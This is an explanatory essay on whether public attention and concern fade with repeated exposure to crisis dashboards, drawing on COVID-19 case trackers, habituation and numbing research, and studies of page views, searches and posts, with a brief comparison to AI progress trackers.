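# Habituation to Public Dashboards in Slow-Moving Crises: COVID-19 Case Counts and AI Progress Trackers

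## What public dashboards do and what it means to stop responding to them

A public dashboard is a web page that shows the current state of a crisis in a few regularly updated numbers and charts. Ensheng Dong, an engineering doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, built the first version of the best-known COVID-19 dashboard in about eight hours in January 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Johns Hopkins Covid dashboard* (2023). He wanted data for his thesis, and friends and family in China had told him about a growing threat. He adapted measles mapping work he had done with his adviser, Lauren Gardner, as Rasmussen-Torvik recounts in *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling* (2022), and the page went online on 22 January.

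The dashboard showed a black map of the world with red circles, larger for larger outbreaks. *An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) lists its contents as the location and number of confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries in every affected country, with a finer breakdown for China, the United States, Australia and Canada. At first the team entered new figures by hand, usually twice a day. From 1 February a program fetched running totals from a Chinese medical site every 15 minutes, while the team kept correcting the figures for other countries by hand. By July 2020 it was collecting reports from more than 3,500 places and refreshing the page every hour, and some users still wanted more frequent updates. Celine Gounder, then an infectious-disease doctor at a New York hospital, told NPR for *As the pandemic ebbs, an influential COVID tracker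 shuts down* (2023) that she reloaded the page repeatedly through the working day.

Rasmussen-Torvik writes that the makers launched the map for epidemiologists and disease modellers. The public used it too, and *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19* (2020) put the views at 140 million by the middle of February 2020. In March, Johns Hopkins built a larger site around the map, the Coronavirus Resource Center, and that month the page drew more visits than the website of the New York Times or that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. CTV News (2023) reported that total views reached one billion in January 2021 and had passed 2.5 billion by early 2023. A running total is a poor way to detect lost interest because it can only go up. These totals work out to a little over 80 million views a month in the first year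 and about 60 million a month in the next two, but the averages hide every peak, and they count page loads, many of which can come from the same person.

Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023 because, according to its notice, US states were publishing less and less and the federal government had expanded its own data service. By then only Arkansas, New York and Puerto Rico still released cases and deaths daily, according to Government Technology's *Johns Hopkins Ends Daily Coronavirus Data Updates* (2023), and home test kits had made the case counts less accurate. NPR adds that the threat was receding. None of these accounts mentions a shrinking audience. The Baltimore Banner (2023), however, described the final totals on the frozen map, 676,609,955 cases and 6,881,955 deaths, as "numbers many became numb to ages ago". The article offers no evidence for this, though most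 of its readers probably found it believable without any.

The same worry applies to a newer kind of public page, the AI progress tracker, which records how capable each newly released AI system is on some fixed measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, reports the length of software task that an AI system can be expected to complete half the time. The Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. Anyone who hopes that such pages will keep public concern in line with the evidence has reason to find out what happened to the audience for case counts.

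### Four responses that can fall separately

People can respond to a number on a dashboard by looking at it (attention), becoming afraid or worried (feeling), judging how large the risk is (belief) and acting on it (action). These responses often occur together in the first weeks of a crisis, so it is easy to treat them as one. Gardner recalled travellers who told her that they had decided because of the map to quit a job and fly home before they got stuck. They had looked, worried, judged the risk and acted within a few days.

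Later on, the four responses can change separately. A woman who opened the map every hour in March 2020 might open it only on Sundays by June, because one look a week is enough to see the trend. Her attention has dropped sharply, but she still thinks the virus is dangerous and still avoids crowds. Her brother might check the figures every morning but feel nothing and book a holiday, so page views alone would make him look more engaged than she is.

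Action is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on more than a person's thoughts and feelings. *Pandemic fatigue* (2020), a policy framework that the World Health Organization's European office published in the first autumn of the pandemic, sorts the influences on protective behaviour into motivation, capability and opportunity. Opportunity includes income, support from an employer and the rules in force. For example, a shop worker might return to work when her employer calls her back, even if she is frightened.

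Each response also leaves a different kind of record. Page views and searches show attention, surveys record what people say they feel and believe, and mobility data (anonymised phone-location records of how much people travel, shop or stay at home) show some of what people do. A decline in one of these does not establish a decline in the others. Mixing them is nevertheless common. In a single sentence, the WHO Europe framework lists the signs of trouble as more people not following the rules, less effort to keep informed, and lower perceptions of risk, which are changes in action, attention and belief respectively.

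Which of the four should have lasted depends on the dashboard's purpose, which its makers described differently at different times. Dong said in June 2020 that he "wanted to alarm people that the situation was getting worse", a remark repeated in the World Economic Forum's *The world’s leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023). The Baltimore Banner reported in 2023 that he and Gardner had said they did not intend to scare anyone. If the purpose was to alarm people, fading fear counts against the dashboard. If it was to help them judge and decide, fear could fade entirely without any loss, provided that belief and action stayed sound.

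Another reason attention might fall before the rest is that a dashboard is pull information, which reaches only people who look it up, so a person can gradually stop checking it without ever deciding to. A phone alert is push information, which is sent to people whether or not they look for it.

### Habituation, fatigue, updating and calibration

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus is repeated, not because its meaning changes. Verbeck, in *Habituation*, gives the example of someone who lives beside a railway line and in time stops responding to the trains. The definition researchers have used since 2009, quoted as current in *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain studies, also excludes responses that weaken because the senses or muscles are tired. The person beside the railway hears as well as before but has learned that the noise doesn't concern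 them. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe habituation as an ability to learn to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up the vast majority of what any animal senses. This is usually a benefit, but it becomes a hazard if the person has to walk across the line.

A case count is only partly like the trains, because the number changes each day while the page's format and general message stay the same. Whether people habituate to that format and message as they do to a noise has to be established by evidence. Dishabituation is the return of a weakened response to a familiar stimulus after a new or different one interrupts, as when an unfamiliar horn startles the neighbour one night and she notices the ordinary trains again for a while. Psychophysical numbing means that each further death or case produces less feeling as the total grows, so a hundred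 more deaths go unnoticed after 100,000, though the first hundred were a shock. Numbing depends on the size of the total, whereas habituation depends on how many times a person has met it. Someone who first opened the Johns Hopkins map on its last day could have been numb to 6.9 million deaths but could not have been habituated to the map.

Pandemic fatigue is weariness and falling motivation to follow protective advice, including the advice to stay informed. For example, a grandfather may know that infections are rising and still fear them, but after eight months go to a birthday dinner because he is no longer willing to celebrate on a screen. WHO Europe first defined pandemic fatigue as demotivation to follow recommended behaviour, emerging gradually over time. In November 2020, it revised the definition to distress that can result in demotivation, which shifts the emphasis from motivation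 to emotion.

The WHO framework lists several causes of fatigue, and some are close to habituation. It says that the perceived threat may shrink as people grow used to the virus, and that even outrageous circumstances come to seem normal with time. It also lists the mounting losses from lockdowns and people's urge to run their own lives, which grows the longer restrictions last. These causes don't depend on how often anyone has seen a number. The framework was written to advise governments that had reported signs of fatigue, and it did not try to measure how much each cause contributed. It noted that after half a year most people still supported the response and wanted to follow public health advice.

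Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) later presented a questionnaire for pandemic fatigue in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*. It has six statements, rated from 1 to 7, and separates fatigue with information from fatigue with behaviour. The distinction is useful in principle but hard to draw in practice. *Pandemic Fatigue and Anxiety Sensitivity as Associated Factors With Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms*, a study of South Korean university students, classifies "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19" under information and a statement about changing the subject when friends bring up the virus under behaviour. Both are about not wanting to hear any more. Agreeing with either statement doesn't show whether a person is tired of the repetition, tired of the rules, or satisfied that there is nothing new to learn.

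Rational updating means reacting less to a number because the danger it stands for has fallen or because people understand it better. A family living beside a river checks the water gauge every hour during a flood and once a month in August because the danger has fallen. Parents who called the doctor about their first child's mild fever give the third child a drink and an early night because they have learned more about fevers, although the danger is the same. From outside, this looks like habituation, since the parents have seen the same thermometer reading many times and respond to it less each time. A fever higher than any before would reveal the difference, because parents who had learned what a mild fever means would call the doctor at once, unlike those who had merely stopped noticing thermometers.

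Calibrated concern rises and falls in proportion to the evidence of danger. A ski tourer has calibrated concern if they read the avalanche bulletin each morning, stay home when the rating is high and go out when it is low, and do this on the ninetieth day of the season as they did on the first. The term is a standard for judging people's reactions, not an explanation of how those reactions came about, and someone could meet the standard for a while by luck.

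### When a weaker response is a failure

By that standard, a falling response is a failure only if the danger has not fallen too. The WHO framework describes this case, in which people perceive less threat as they get used to the virus even though epidemiological data show that the risk is growing.

It is much less clear whether lower concern was a mistake in early 2023. The World Economic Forum's article gives 35,600 deaths worldwide over 28 days, or about 1,270 a day, while the 6.9 million deaths on the frozen map average roughly 6,000 a day over the dashboard's life. Someone who worried a fifth as much in early 2023 as in an average month of the pandemic would have been responding in proportion to reported deaths, and vaccines had greatly reduced the chance that an infected person would die. But many governments had stopped requiring reports of infections, so some of the apparent improvement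 may be missing data. The improvement was also uneven. In Senegal 16% of people had received at least one dose of vaccine, and in Madagascar 8.4%, so a drop in concern that made sense in a well-vaccinated country could have been a mistake there, even though everyone saw the same world map.

No rule converts a number of deaths into the correct amount of worry, so it is hard to say that people cared too little at any single moment. Perhaps 1,270 deaths a day deserved more concern than they got; the World Economic Forum's article warned against complacency and a cycle of panic and neglect. It is easier to compare two moments, or two places, where the danger was about equal but people had seen the numbers for different lengths of time. If the response is weaker where people had seen them for longer, habituation becomes a serious candidate explanation, although tiredness with restrictions usually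 grows over the same months and has to be separated from it.

Gardner said in 2023 that hospital admissions had become the most reliable guide to the spread of the virus, so people who had stopped following case counts had given up a measure that its own publishers trusted less than before. There were also fewer dashboards to follow. In *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States*, Clarkson (2023) tracked 111 sites that Americans were likely to use, starting in August 2020. By June 2022, when US deaths had dropped below 400 a day, 29 of the sites had disappeared or stopped updating. Florida's health department had replaced its dashboard with a weekly downloadable document. NPR stopped updating its own tracker in February 2023, saying that readers could find what they needed from the CDC, and Our World in Data (2023), a widely used source of charts, switched its case and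 death series from Johns Hopkins data to weekly WHO figures. A site can lose visitors because they have become numb to the figures or because they now get them elsewhere.

People responded less to the daily figures as the pandemic went on, in at least some of the four ways. The evidence has to show whether repeated exposure to the figures caused this or something else did.

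## Why a response to repeated numbers might weaken

People might react less to the daily figures for at least five reasons: habituation, psychophysical numbing, rational updating, pandemic fatigue, and competition from other events for their attention. More than one can apply to the same person. What would restore the response depends on which of them weakened it.

### Habituation

Psychologists have recognised habituation by much the same pattern for sixty years. Richard Thompson and W. A. Spencer set out nine criteria in 1966, which are condensed in *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout. In August 2007 Thompson met thirteen other researchers, who between them study habituation in a wide range of species, to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) substantially changed only a few of the criteria and added one on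 long-term habituation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives all ten in shortened form.

To count as habituation, a response has to fall as the stimulus repeats and then level off. According to the handout, the fall usually follows a negative exponential, meaning that each repetition removes the same fraction of what is left. If a woman hears the case count every morning and her alarm drops by a tenth each time, she loses about half of it in the first week but only 6% of the original amount in the fourth.

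The response also recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops. If someone goes without news for two weeks, the first count they see afterward should alarm them more than the last one they saw before the break. Their alarm should then fade faster than it did the first time, because habituation speeds up with each round of repetition and rest. In a pandemic that comes in waves, people's alarm should return after a quiet summer, and it should fade sooner in the third wave than in the second.

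More frequent repetition makes the response fall faster or further, and also makes it recover faster once the repetition stops. People who saw case counts every hour should therefore have lost interest sooner than people who saw them once a week, and publishers can control how often they update the counts. Weak stimuli lose their effect more quickly than strong ones, and a very intense stimulus may hardly lose it at all. A case count is fairly mild for most readers, but it may go on frightening someone whose father lives in a care home.

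Habituation to one stimulus carries over only partly to others, so people still respond to something sufficiently different. People who react strongly to news of a new variant may just be reacting to something new. This is easy to confuse with dishabituation, which occurs only if the news also makes them respond again to the ordinary case count. Dishabituation weakens with repetition.

The remaining criteria concern how long the effect lasts. Further repetition after the response has stopped weakening can delay its recovery, and some kinds of repetition have effects that last for hours, days or weeks. A pandemic lasts for years, so explaining a two-year decline by habituation stretches the criteria, although people who saw the figures every day had little time away from them for their response to recover.

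Most of the evidence behind the list comes from cases in which a stimulus triggers a reaction, such as a bang that makes someone flinch. With a dashboard, the person acts first by opening it and then sees the number. Lloyd and colleagues argue that rewards habituate too. In their laboratory, animals that could turn on a light did so less and less within a session, and they responded more slowly when the light came on more often. Animals working for food or water respond faster when rewards come more often. Being full can't explain the decline in responses to the light, since a light is neither food nor drink.

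Someone who stops opening the case map may have grown used to what it offers, or may have learned what they wanted to know. Similarly, someone may stop eating because of fullness or habituation. Researchers can separate the two by changing something that doesn't affect hunger, and Lloyd and colleagues cite a finding that people eat more when they watch television during a meal. The equivalent for a dashboard would be to change the colours or layout while keeping the figures the same.

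### Psychophysical numbing

Psychophysical numbing applies to deaths an idea that nineteenth-century researchers developed for the senses. Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it grows by a roughly fixed percentage. If someone can just feel 2 grams added to a 100-gram letter, they need 20 grams added to a one-kilogram parcel. Gustav Fechner treated each of these barely noticeable steps as the same amount of sensation and added them up, which gives a logarithm. For deaths, the law is

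R = k ln(D/D0)

where R is the strength of the response, D is the number of deaths a day, D0 is the number below which people do not respond at all, and k is how sensitive they are. Suppose D0 is 10. A day with 100 deaths then produces a response of k ln 10, or about 2.3k, and a day with 10,000 deaths produces k ln 1,000, or about 6.9k. Deaths have risen a hundredfold and the response has only tripled, so the response per death has fallen by about 97%.

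The threshold of 10 is only for illustration. In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) tested the law on tweets from 12 countries and, wherever it fitted, estimated thresholds of about five deaths a day or fewer. At a threshold of five, a rise from 100 to 10,000 deaths multiplies the response by about 2.5. They also tested the power law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens preferred, in which the response is proportional to deaths raised to some exponent below one. Their estimated exponents ranged from 0.085 to 0.36, which imply that a hundredfold rise in deaths multiplies the response by between 1.5 and about 5. Under both formulas, the response grows much more slowly than the deaths.

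People show the same pattern when they choose which lives to save. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to earn a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Participants valued a life less when it was a smaller share of the total.

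None of this explains why a response would fade. If people respond to daily deaths by the logarithmic law, their response rises with the deaths and stays level when the deaths stay level. Slovic makes a similar objection to using the law to explain indifference to genocide, because it implies a strong first reaction that holds up as the losses grow. He instead cites evidence that statistics evoke little feeling. In one experiment, people gave far more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than to a cause described in figures about millions of hungry people. But this alone doesn't explain fading either, because it implies that people would have felt little about case counts from the first day.

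Numbing can make the response fade if people respond to the running total, the figure that the Johns Hopkins map showed. Suppose 100 people die every day. On the tenth day the total goes from 900 to 1,000, and the response rises by k ln(1,000/900), or about 0.105k. On the hundredth day the total goes from 9,900 to 10,000, and the response rises by about 0.010k, a tenth as much for the same number of deaths. Dyer and Kolic found that cumulative figures matched most of their categories of language better than daily ones did, but they used the daily figures because they doubted that the better match would last, given how much people forget.

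### Rational updating

The response can also weaken because the same number comes to indicate less danger. Imagine a region of 10 million people with 10,000 infections a day, of which 1% are fatal. The virus kills 100 people a day, so the average resident's chance of catching it today and dying of it is 1 in 100,000. A year later there are 30,000 infections a day, but vaccines and better treatment have cut the fatality rate to a third of 1%. The virus still kills 100 people a day, and the average resident's risk is the same.

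Now suppose that in both years people make 30% fewer trips than they did before the pandemic. This is reasonable, because the danger is the same. But a researcher who compares trips with infections will find that travel fell by 3 percentage points for every 1,000 daily cases in the first year and by only 1 point in the second. The response per case has fallen by two thirds, even though people have not habituated.

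Infections could behave like this without anyone calculating a risk. In a model by Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, people meet less when daily deaths rise and more when they fall. Infections then settle for a while at a plateau of about

i = (d/f)(R0 − 1)^(1/k)

where i is new infections a day, d is the number of daily deaths at which people's caution halves transmission, f is the share of infections that are fatal, R0 is the number of people each case would infect if nobody took care, and k here is how sharply people react. One of their settings, again for 10 million people, has d = 50, f = 0.01, R0 = 3 and k = 1, which gives 10,000 infections and 100 deaths a day. Cut f to a third and the plateau moves to 30,000 infections with deaths still at 100. The people in the model have followed one unchanging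 rule throughout.

Whether their behaviour is right depends on what they are trying to avoid. If infection often causes months of illness, and vaccines prevent that less well than they prevent death, then tripling infections makes things worse and people should be more careful than before. The example also uses the average risk for everyone. A man on drugs that suppress his immune system may get little protection from a vaccine, so tripling infections could nearly triple his risk.

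People can reasonably respond less to the same numbers even if the fatality rate never changes, as with the parents who had learned about mild fevers. In early 2020 nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and when a threat might be terrible, it makes sense to be more careful than the average estimate would suggest. Once people know more, they can relax.

### Pandemic fatigue

Habituation and numbing weaken the effect of the number itself, while pandemic fatigue comes from the growing burden of acting on it. A waiter who stays home loses two weeks' pay in the first two weeks, and after six months he may have used up his savings.

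Weitz and colleagues found some evidence of this. If people responded only to current deaths, they would travel least when deaths peaked and start going out again afterwards. But in most of the 17 US states studied, people started going out more before deaths peaked, with New York and Washington the exceptions. The researchers then changed their model so that travel drifts back to normal as deaths accumulate, while each meeting becomes less risky because people have adopted lasting measures such as masks. The new version reproduced the order of events in nearly all the states.

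The model's added element is called fatigue, but in the equations it depends on the cumulative number of deaths, and the burden of staying at home doesn't appear. The same equation could just as well describe people who had become numb to the running total. The model is presented as a proof of concept, and it does show that current deaths alone could not have driven behaviour.

Fatigue is easier to identify in people who give up burdensome precautions while they are still worried and still following the news, like the grandfather who went to the birthday dinner. If fatigue is the cause, people should abandon the most burdensome precautions, such as not seeing their grandchildren for a year, before easier ones, such as wearing a mask in a shop. That pattern alone proves little, though, because people who have become less afraid for any reason will also drop the most burdensome precautions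 first, as these take the most fear to justify.

### Competition for attention

The four explanations so far concern how people relate to the pandemic, but people may also look away because something else has happened. The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of this in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is vital and remains largely unsolved, and called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle".

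Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the first, experts know about a problem but the public mostly ignores it. The second is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People then realise how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a last stage with only occasional revivals of interest. A New Zealand commentary, Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19*, places the country's first lockdown in the stage of alarmed discovery, describing it as the dramatic action that a frightened public demanded. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of organisations and found that the activity peaked at the same time as the concern or immediately after it. Organisations can therefore be busiest with a problem just as public concern begins to fall.

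Much of the weakening can come from changes in news coverage. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who describes how journalists cover a shooting or a natural disaster intensely, then move on to fresher stories unless new events hold their attention. The public then turns to other concerns as well. On this account, someone may stop checking the case map the week an election campaign starts, even though he still thinks the virus is just as dangerous.

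The cycle overlaps with some of the other explanations. When people lose interest because they realize how much they would have to give up for a solution, that is close to pandemic fatigue, and boredom with a story is close to habituation. The cycle adds displacement, in which one subject pushes another out of public attention. If displacement causes the decline, interest should drop when a large rival story breaks and could return when that story ends, even if the case numbers have not changed.

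### Telling the explanations apart

The table sets out what each explanation, acting alone, would lead one to expect in seven situations.

| Situation | Habituation | Psychophysical numbing | Rational updating | Pandemic fatigue | Competition for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see the figures many more times, and daily deaths stay the same | Response falls, then levels off | Steady if people follow daily deaths; falls if they follow the total | Steady, unless people learn more about the danger | Falls while precautions stay costly | Depends on other news |
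| Daily deaths rise a hundredfold, over too short a time for much repetition | Rises strongly | Rises far less than deaths do | Rises with the danger | Rises, least for costly precautions | Rises if the deaths lead the news |
| The figures stop for a month; danger and rules stay the same | Recovers at least partly when they resume | No change | No change | No change | Depends on other news |
| A new variant appears and nobody knows how severe it is | Returns for a while, less with each new variant | No change until deaths rise | Returns until people know the severity | Costly precautions hardly return | Returns while the variant is news |
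| People weigh cheap and costly precautions; daily deaths stay the same | Both weaken as worry fades | Both hold if people follow daily deaths | Both hold | Costly ones weaken even if worry holds | Both weaken as people think about the virus less |
| Each infection becomes deadlier; case counts stay the same | Stays weak | Rises less than deaths do | Rises | Cheap precautions return first | Rises if the change makes news |
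| A war or an election takes over the news | Some recovery later, if people stop seeing the figures | No change | No change | No change | Falls at once, may return later |

A single event often fits several explanations. A new variant can interrupt a habit of ignoring the figures simply because it is new, but it may also be more dangerous, which is a good reason to pay attention again. People in Japan responded more strongly to case counts when new variants arrived in the fourth wave. In *Unravelling habituation for COVID-19-related information*, Fukui (2024) interprets this as a drop in habituation, but had no prefecture-level data on how severe each variant was, so the response could equally have been rational updating. Knowing how long the response lasts would help distinguish the two. If people were updating, they should relax when a variant proves mild and stay careful when it proves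 severe. If the variant only interrupted their habituation, the response should fade with repetition in both cases.

A quiet summer also makes habituation hard to identify. Deaths fall, newspapers run fewer stories about the virus, governments lift restrictions, and people go weeks without looking at a chart. If people respond strongly again in October, they may have recovered from habituation, but they may also have had a rest from the rules, noticed that deaths are rising, or read more news about the virus. Isolating habituation would require the figures to disappear for a while without any change in the danger, the restrictions or the rest of the news, which hardly ever happens outside an experiment.

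The shape of a falling curve does little to distinguish habituation from numbing to a running total. Habituation usually produces a steep fall that levels off. With steady daily deaths, numbing to the total does too, because each day's deaths are a smaller share of the total than the previous day's were. The two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data on page views or trips, and a gradual improvement in treatment could produce a similar curve. Comparing new and regular visitors helps more. Among people who know equally much about the virus, someone who first opens the map on the hundredth day should react as weakly as a daily visitor if numbing to the total is the cause, and more strongly if habituation is.

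Changing a dashboard's display without changing its figures comes closest to a clean test of habituation. A new layout doesn't make the virus more dangerous, make precautions less burdensome, or change the total. If people start worrying about the same numbers again after the redesign, habituation is the only one of the five explanations that would have predicted it. Extra visits alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since people might only have come to look at the new design.

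## Records of attention: page views, searches and posts

Attention is the easiest of the four responses to trace, because websites log visits, and search engines and social networks store what people type. But published traffic records for case dashboards are rare, so most of the evidence comes from search engines, Wikipedia and social media, where people saw the same news in other forms.

### Visits to dashboards

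The fullest record comes from the Western Cape, a South African province with about 4.8 million adults. Its premier launched a public dashboard on 30 April 2020, seven weeks after the first case there, when the province had recorded 2,371 cases. In *Evaluation of a public COVID-19 dashboard in the Western Cape, South Africa* (2022), Ismail, Morden and colleagues, health officials in the provincial government, counted 2,248,456 views in the first year and compared daily views in five periods.

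| Period | Dates | Median views a day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 April to 14 May 2020 | 13,903 |
| First wave | 15 May to 31 August 2020 | 8,950 |
| First lull | 1 September to 15 October 2020 | 3,469 |
| Second wave | 16 October 2020 to 28 February 2021 | 4,779 |
| Second lull | 1 March to 29 April 2021 | 3,140 |

Views fell by three quarters between the launch and the first lull. Some of that fall came while the epidemic was growing, since median views were higher in the launch fortnight than during the first wave that followed. Habituation would produce this pattern. But Ismail and colleagues attribute the high start to the premier's backing and heavy press coverage. Someone in Cape Town who heard about the page on the news and opened it only once would add to the launch figures without having become habituated.

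Page views stopped falling once the casual visitors had gone. Median views in the two lulls, which were five months apart, did not differ significantly. Readers came back between the lulls, so many had evidently stopped looking without losing interest for good. The busiest day of the second wave, at about the time cases peaked in January 2021, drew 10,984 views. That was more than three times the level of either lull and more than the page drew on at least three quarters of the days in the first wave.

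The second wave's median was still 47% below the first's. The response may have recovered after a rest and then faded sooner, or readers may have learned during the first wave what a wave meant for them. The median also depends on the dates chosen. Ismail and colleagues start the second wave in mid-October, long before its peak, and on a quarter of its days the page drew 3,520 views or fewer, about the level of a lull. They compare views across periods, not against the number of cases or deaths, so their figures can't show whether readers responded less to the same amount of danger.

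The analytics counted page loads and could not distinguish individual visitors. A floor of 3,000 views a day could be 3,000 people looking once or 600 people looking five times. Even if every view in the launch fortnight had come from a different adult in the province, the dashboard would have reached only about one adult in 345 on a typical day.

In May 2021 a pop-up window on the dashboard invited visitors to take a survey, and 794 adults did. Of these, 76.4% said the dashboard had influenced their personal planning and behaviour. Just over half of all respondents looked at it every day, and the share rose with age, from 29.5% of those under 30 to 65.1% of those over 70. Older people may have looked more often because they were in more danger from the virus, or because many of them had more free time.

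These daily readers suggest that repetition doesn't always make people lose interest in a number. Some of them must have opened the page hundreds of times, and most respondents still described it as useful. But the survey was a pop-up on the page, so it could reach only people who were still visiting after a year, during a lull, and were willing to answer questions. If traffic held at its spring level, the page had around 50,000 views while the survey was open, so most visits ended without a response. The respondents were also better off than the province as a whole, with 5% unemployed compared with a provincial rate of 25.8%. Nobody had asked the same questions in 2020, so the survey can't show whether the dashboard's influence on its loyal readers had shrunk.

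Traffic followed a similar pattern at a smaller site, covidcompare.io, which displayed forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. It had 2,407 visitors in December 2020, when it launched and its makers publicised it on Twitter. According to *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization*, it had 344 in March 2021, 396 in April and 504 in May. The 86% fall from December to March shows how much of a launch audience can come from publicity. The later growth is encouraging for the site but amounts to only 160 more monthly visitors.

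Wikipedia's page views suggest a slowdown on a far larger scale. *AI-assisted tracking of worldwide non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* reports that Wikipedia's pages about the pandemic, eventually nearly 7,000 of them, had 440 million views by August 2020 and 579 million by January 2021. Counting from January 2020, that is roughly 60 million views a month up to August and under 30 million a month afterwards. These averages are crude because neither total has an exact date and the first includes the large peak that spring.

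One very popular page can easily distort totals and averages like these. Canada's federal government publishes notices about outbreaks of gut infections, and *A descriptive analysis of multi-jurisdictional enteric illness messaging web analytics data, 2020–2022* reports that they averaged 4,122 views in 2020 and 1,826 in 2022. The drop is weak evidence that the public was growing tired of health warnings, because a single notice in 2020 drew 257,256 views and the differences between the years were not statistically significant.

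### Searches and posts while infections rose

Attention to COVID-19 first collapsed before most of the world had an outbreak. Dewhurst, Alshaabi and colleagues (2020), in *Divergent modes of online collective attention to the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed a random tenth of all tweets from September 2019 to the end of April 2020. In 24 languages, they found two phases of talk about the virus, one that rose and collapsed after the first reports from China in late January, and another that began in March. Alshaabi, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *How the world's collective attention is being paid to a pandemic*, add that attention fell while the virus was spreading out from China.

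In hindsight, people lost interest at a very bad time. But by then, a Twitter user in Madrid had seen three weeks of alarming news about a distant city and no change in her own. Her interest might have faded because the news was repetitive, or because she reasonably but mistakenly judged that the danger was elsewhere. The second phase fits either explanation, because by March the news was both new and local.

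Searches followed the same course more quickly. *Assessing Public Interest Based on Wikipedia's Most Visited Medical Articles* summarises a study by Bento and colleagues, which found that Americans' searches for "coronavirus" jumped straight after officials announced the first case and returned to their earlier level within one or two weeks. People then searched instead for topics such as quarantine, school closures, tests, masks and grocery delivery. They seem to have found out what the virus was and moved on to what to do about it. A researcher who tracked only the word "coronavirus" would have recorded this as a loss of interest.

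Judging from such records whether attention matched the danger requires comparing them with the number of infections, and the comparison can mislead. Doogan, Buntine and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for English-language tweets from January to April 2020 in *Public Perceptions and Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Across Six Countries*. Daily tweets were strongly correlated with daily cases in Australia (r = 0.837) and New Zealand (r = 0.747). The correlation was not significant in Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom or the United States, where tweets dwindled while cases kept rising.

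Doogan and colleagues suggest that the correlation in Australia and New Zealand may be explained by both countries bringing their outbreaks under control within those four months. Interest in the virus faded everywhere in April, and in these two countries the outbreaks happened to subside at the same time, so the correlation does not show that people there had better calibrated concern.

The same caution applies to a larger body of work on Google searches. Saegner and Austys (2022), in *Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends*, reviewed 54 studies, of which 83% reported that searches could help to predict outbreaks. But nearly three quarters of the studies used data from January to May 2020, and two curves that both rise in March and fall in May will correlate regardless of what connects them. Saegner and Austys also note that people later searched less even when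 infections peaked. They suggest that people had learned the symptoms and protective measures, lost interest in the news, and grown tired of lockdowns. Several of the studies with negative results attributed searches to media coverage or official announcements rather than infections.

### News coverage and the effect of repetition

Doubts about what drives searches make it useful to measure news coverage alongside infections. In *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues (2020) measured both in Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada between February and mid-May 2020, using 227,768 news articles and 13,448 YouTube videos from mainstream outlets to track coverage. They measured the public's response by 278 million views of Wikipedia's pandemic pages and by comments on Reddit's coronavirus forum from users who had mentioned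 where they lived. In all four countries, comments and page views peaked before infections and news coverage did, then fell sharply while infections and coverage stayed high.

The researchers tried to predict attention in three ways: from infections in the same country, from the amount of news, and from the amount of news together with a memory of earlier news. The third version is

y(t) = a × news(t) + b × M(t)

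where y(t) is the number of comments or page views at time t, news(t) is the amount of coverage at that time, and M(t) adds up the earlier coverage, with older coverage counting for less. If b is negative, the same amount of news attracts less attention after a month of heavy coverage than it would have attracted at the start.

In their June 2020 preprint, infections alone gave the worst predictions for both websites in all four countries, and news with memory gave the best, even after a penalty for the extra term. In all eight cases b was negative, from −0.15 for Wikipedia in Italy to −0.48 for Reddit in the United States. Gozzi and colleagues call this saturation. It is the closest the attention records come to measuring how repetition weakens a response.

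A negative b does not show that people habituated, because anything else that built up over the same weeks would also produce one. A student who looked up the incubation period in March had no reason to look it up again in April, however many articles appeared. Wikipedia page views are especially prone to this problem, because people go there for facts that stay the same. Case counts change daily, so readers have more reason to return to a dashboard than to an encyclopaedia. Weariness with lockdown also built up over those weeks. And any series that peaks before the news will tend to produce a negative b, because a lot of news has accumulated by the time attention is falling.

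Gozzi and colleagues did not count television, which they rank first among the channels they left out. Every record of clicks has the same gap. A retired couple who watched the evening bulletin kept seeing the day's cases and deaths even if they never visited a website or searched again. Reddit's users are disproportionately young men, and only 445 of the commenters were from Italy.

The topics people discussed also changed. The researchers sorted the articles that Reddit users shared into 64 topics and compared the timing of comments and press coverage. Interest in schools, lockdowns, care homes and medical staff grew faster on Reddit than in the press, then faded while the press was still covering them. Although total attention was shrinking, people were turning to new questions about reopening, vaccines and immunity by early May.

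### Brief returns of interest

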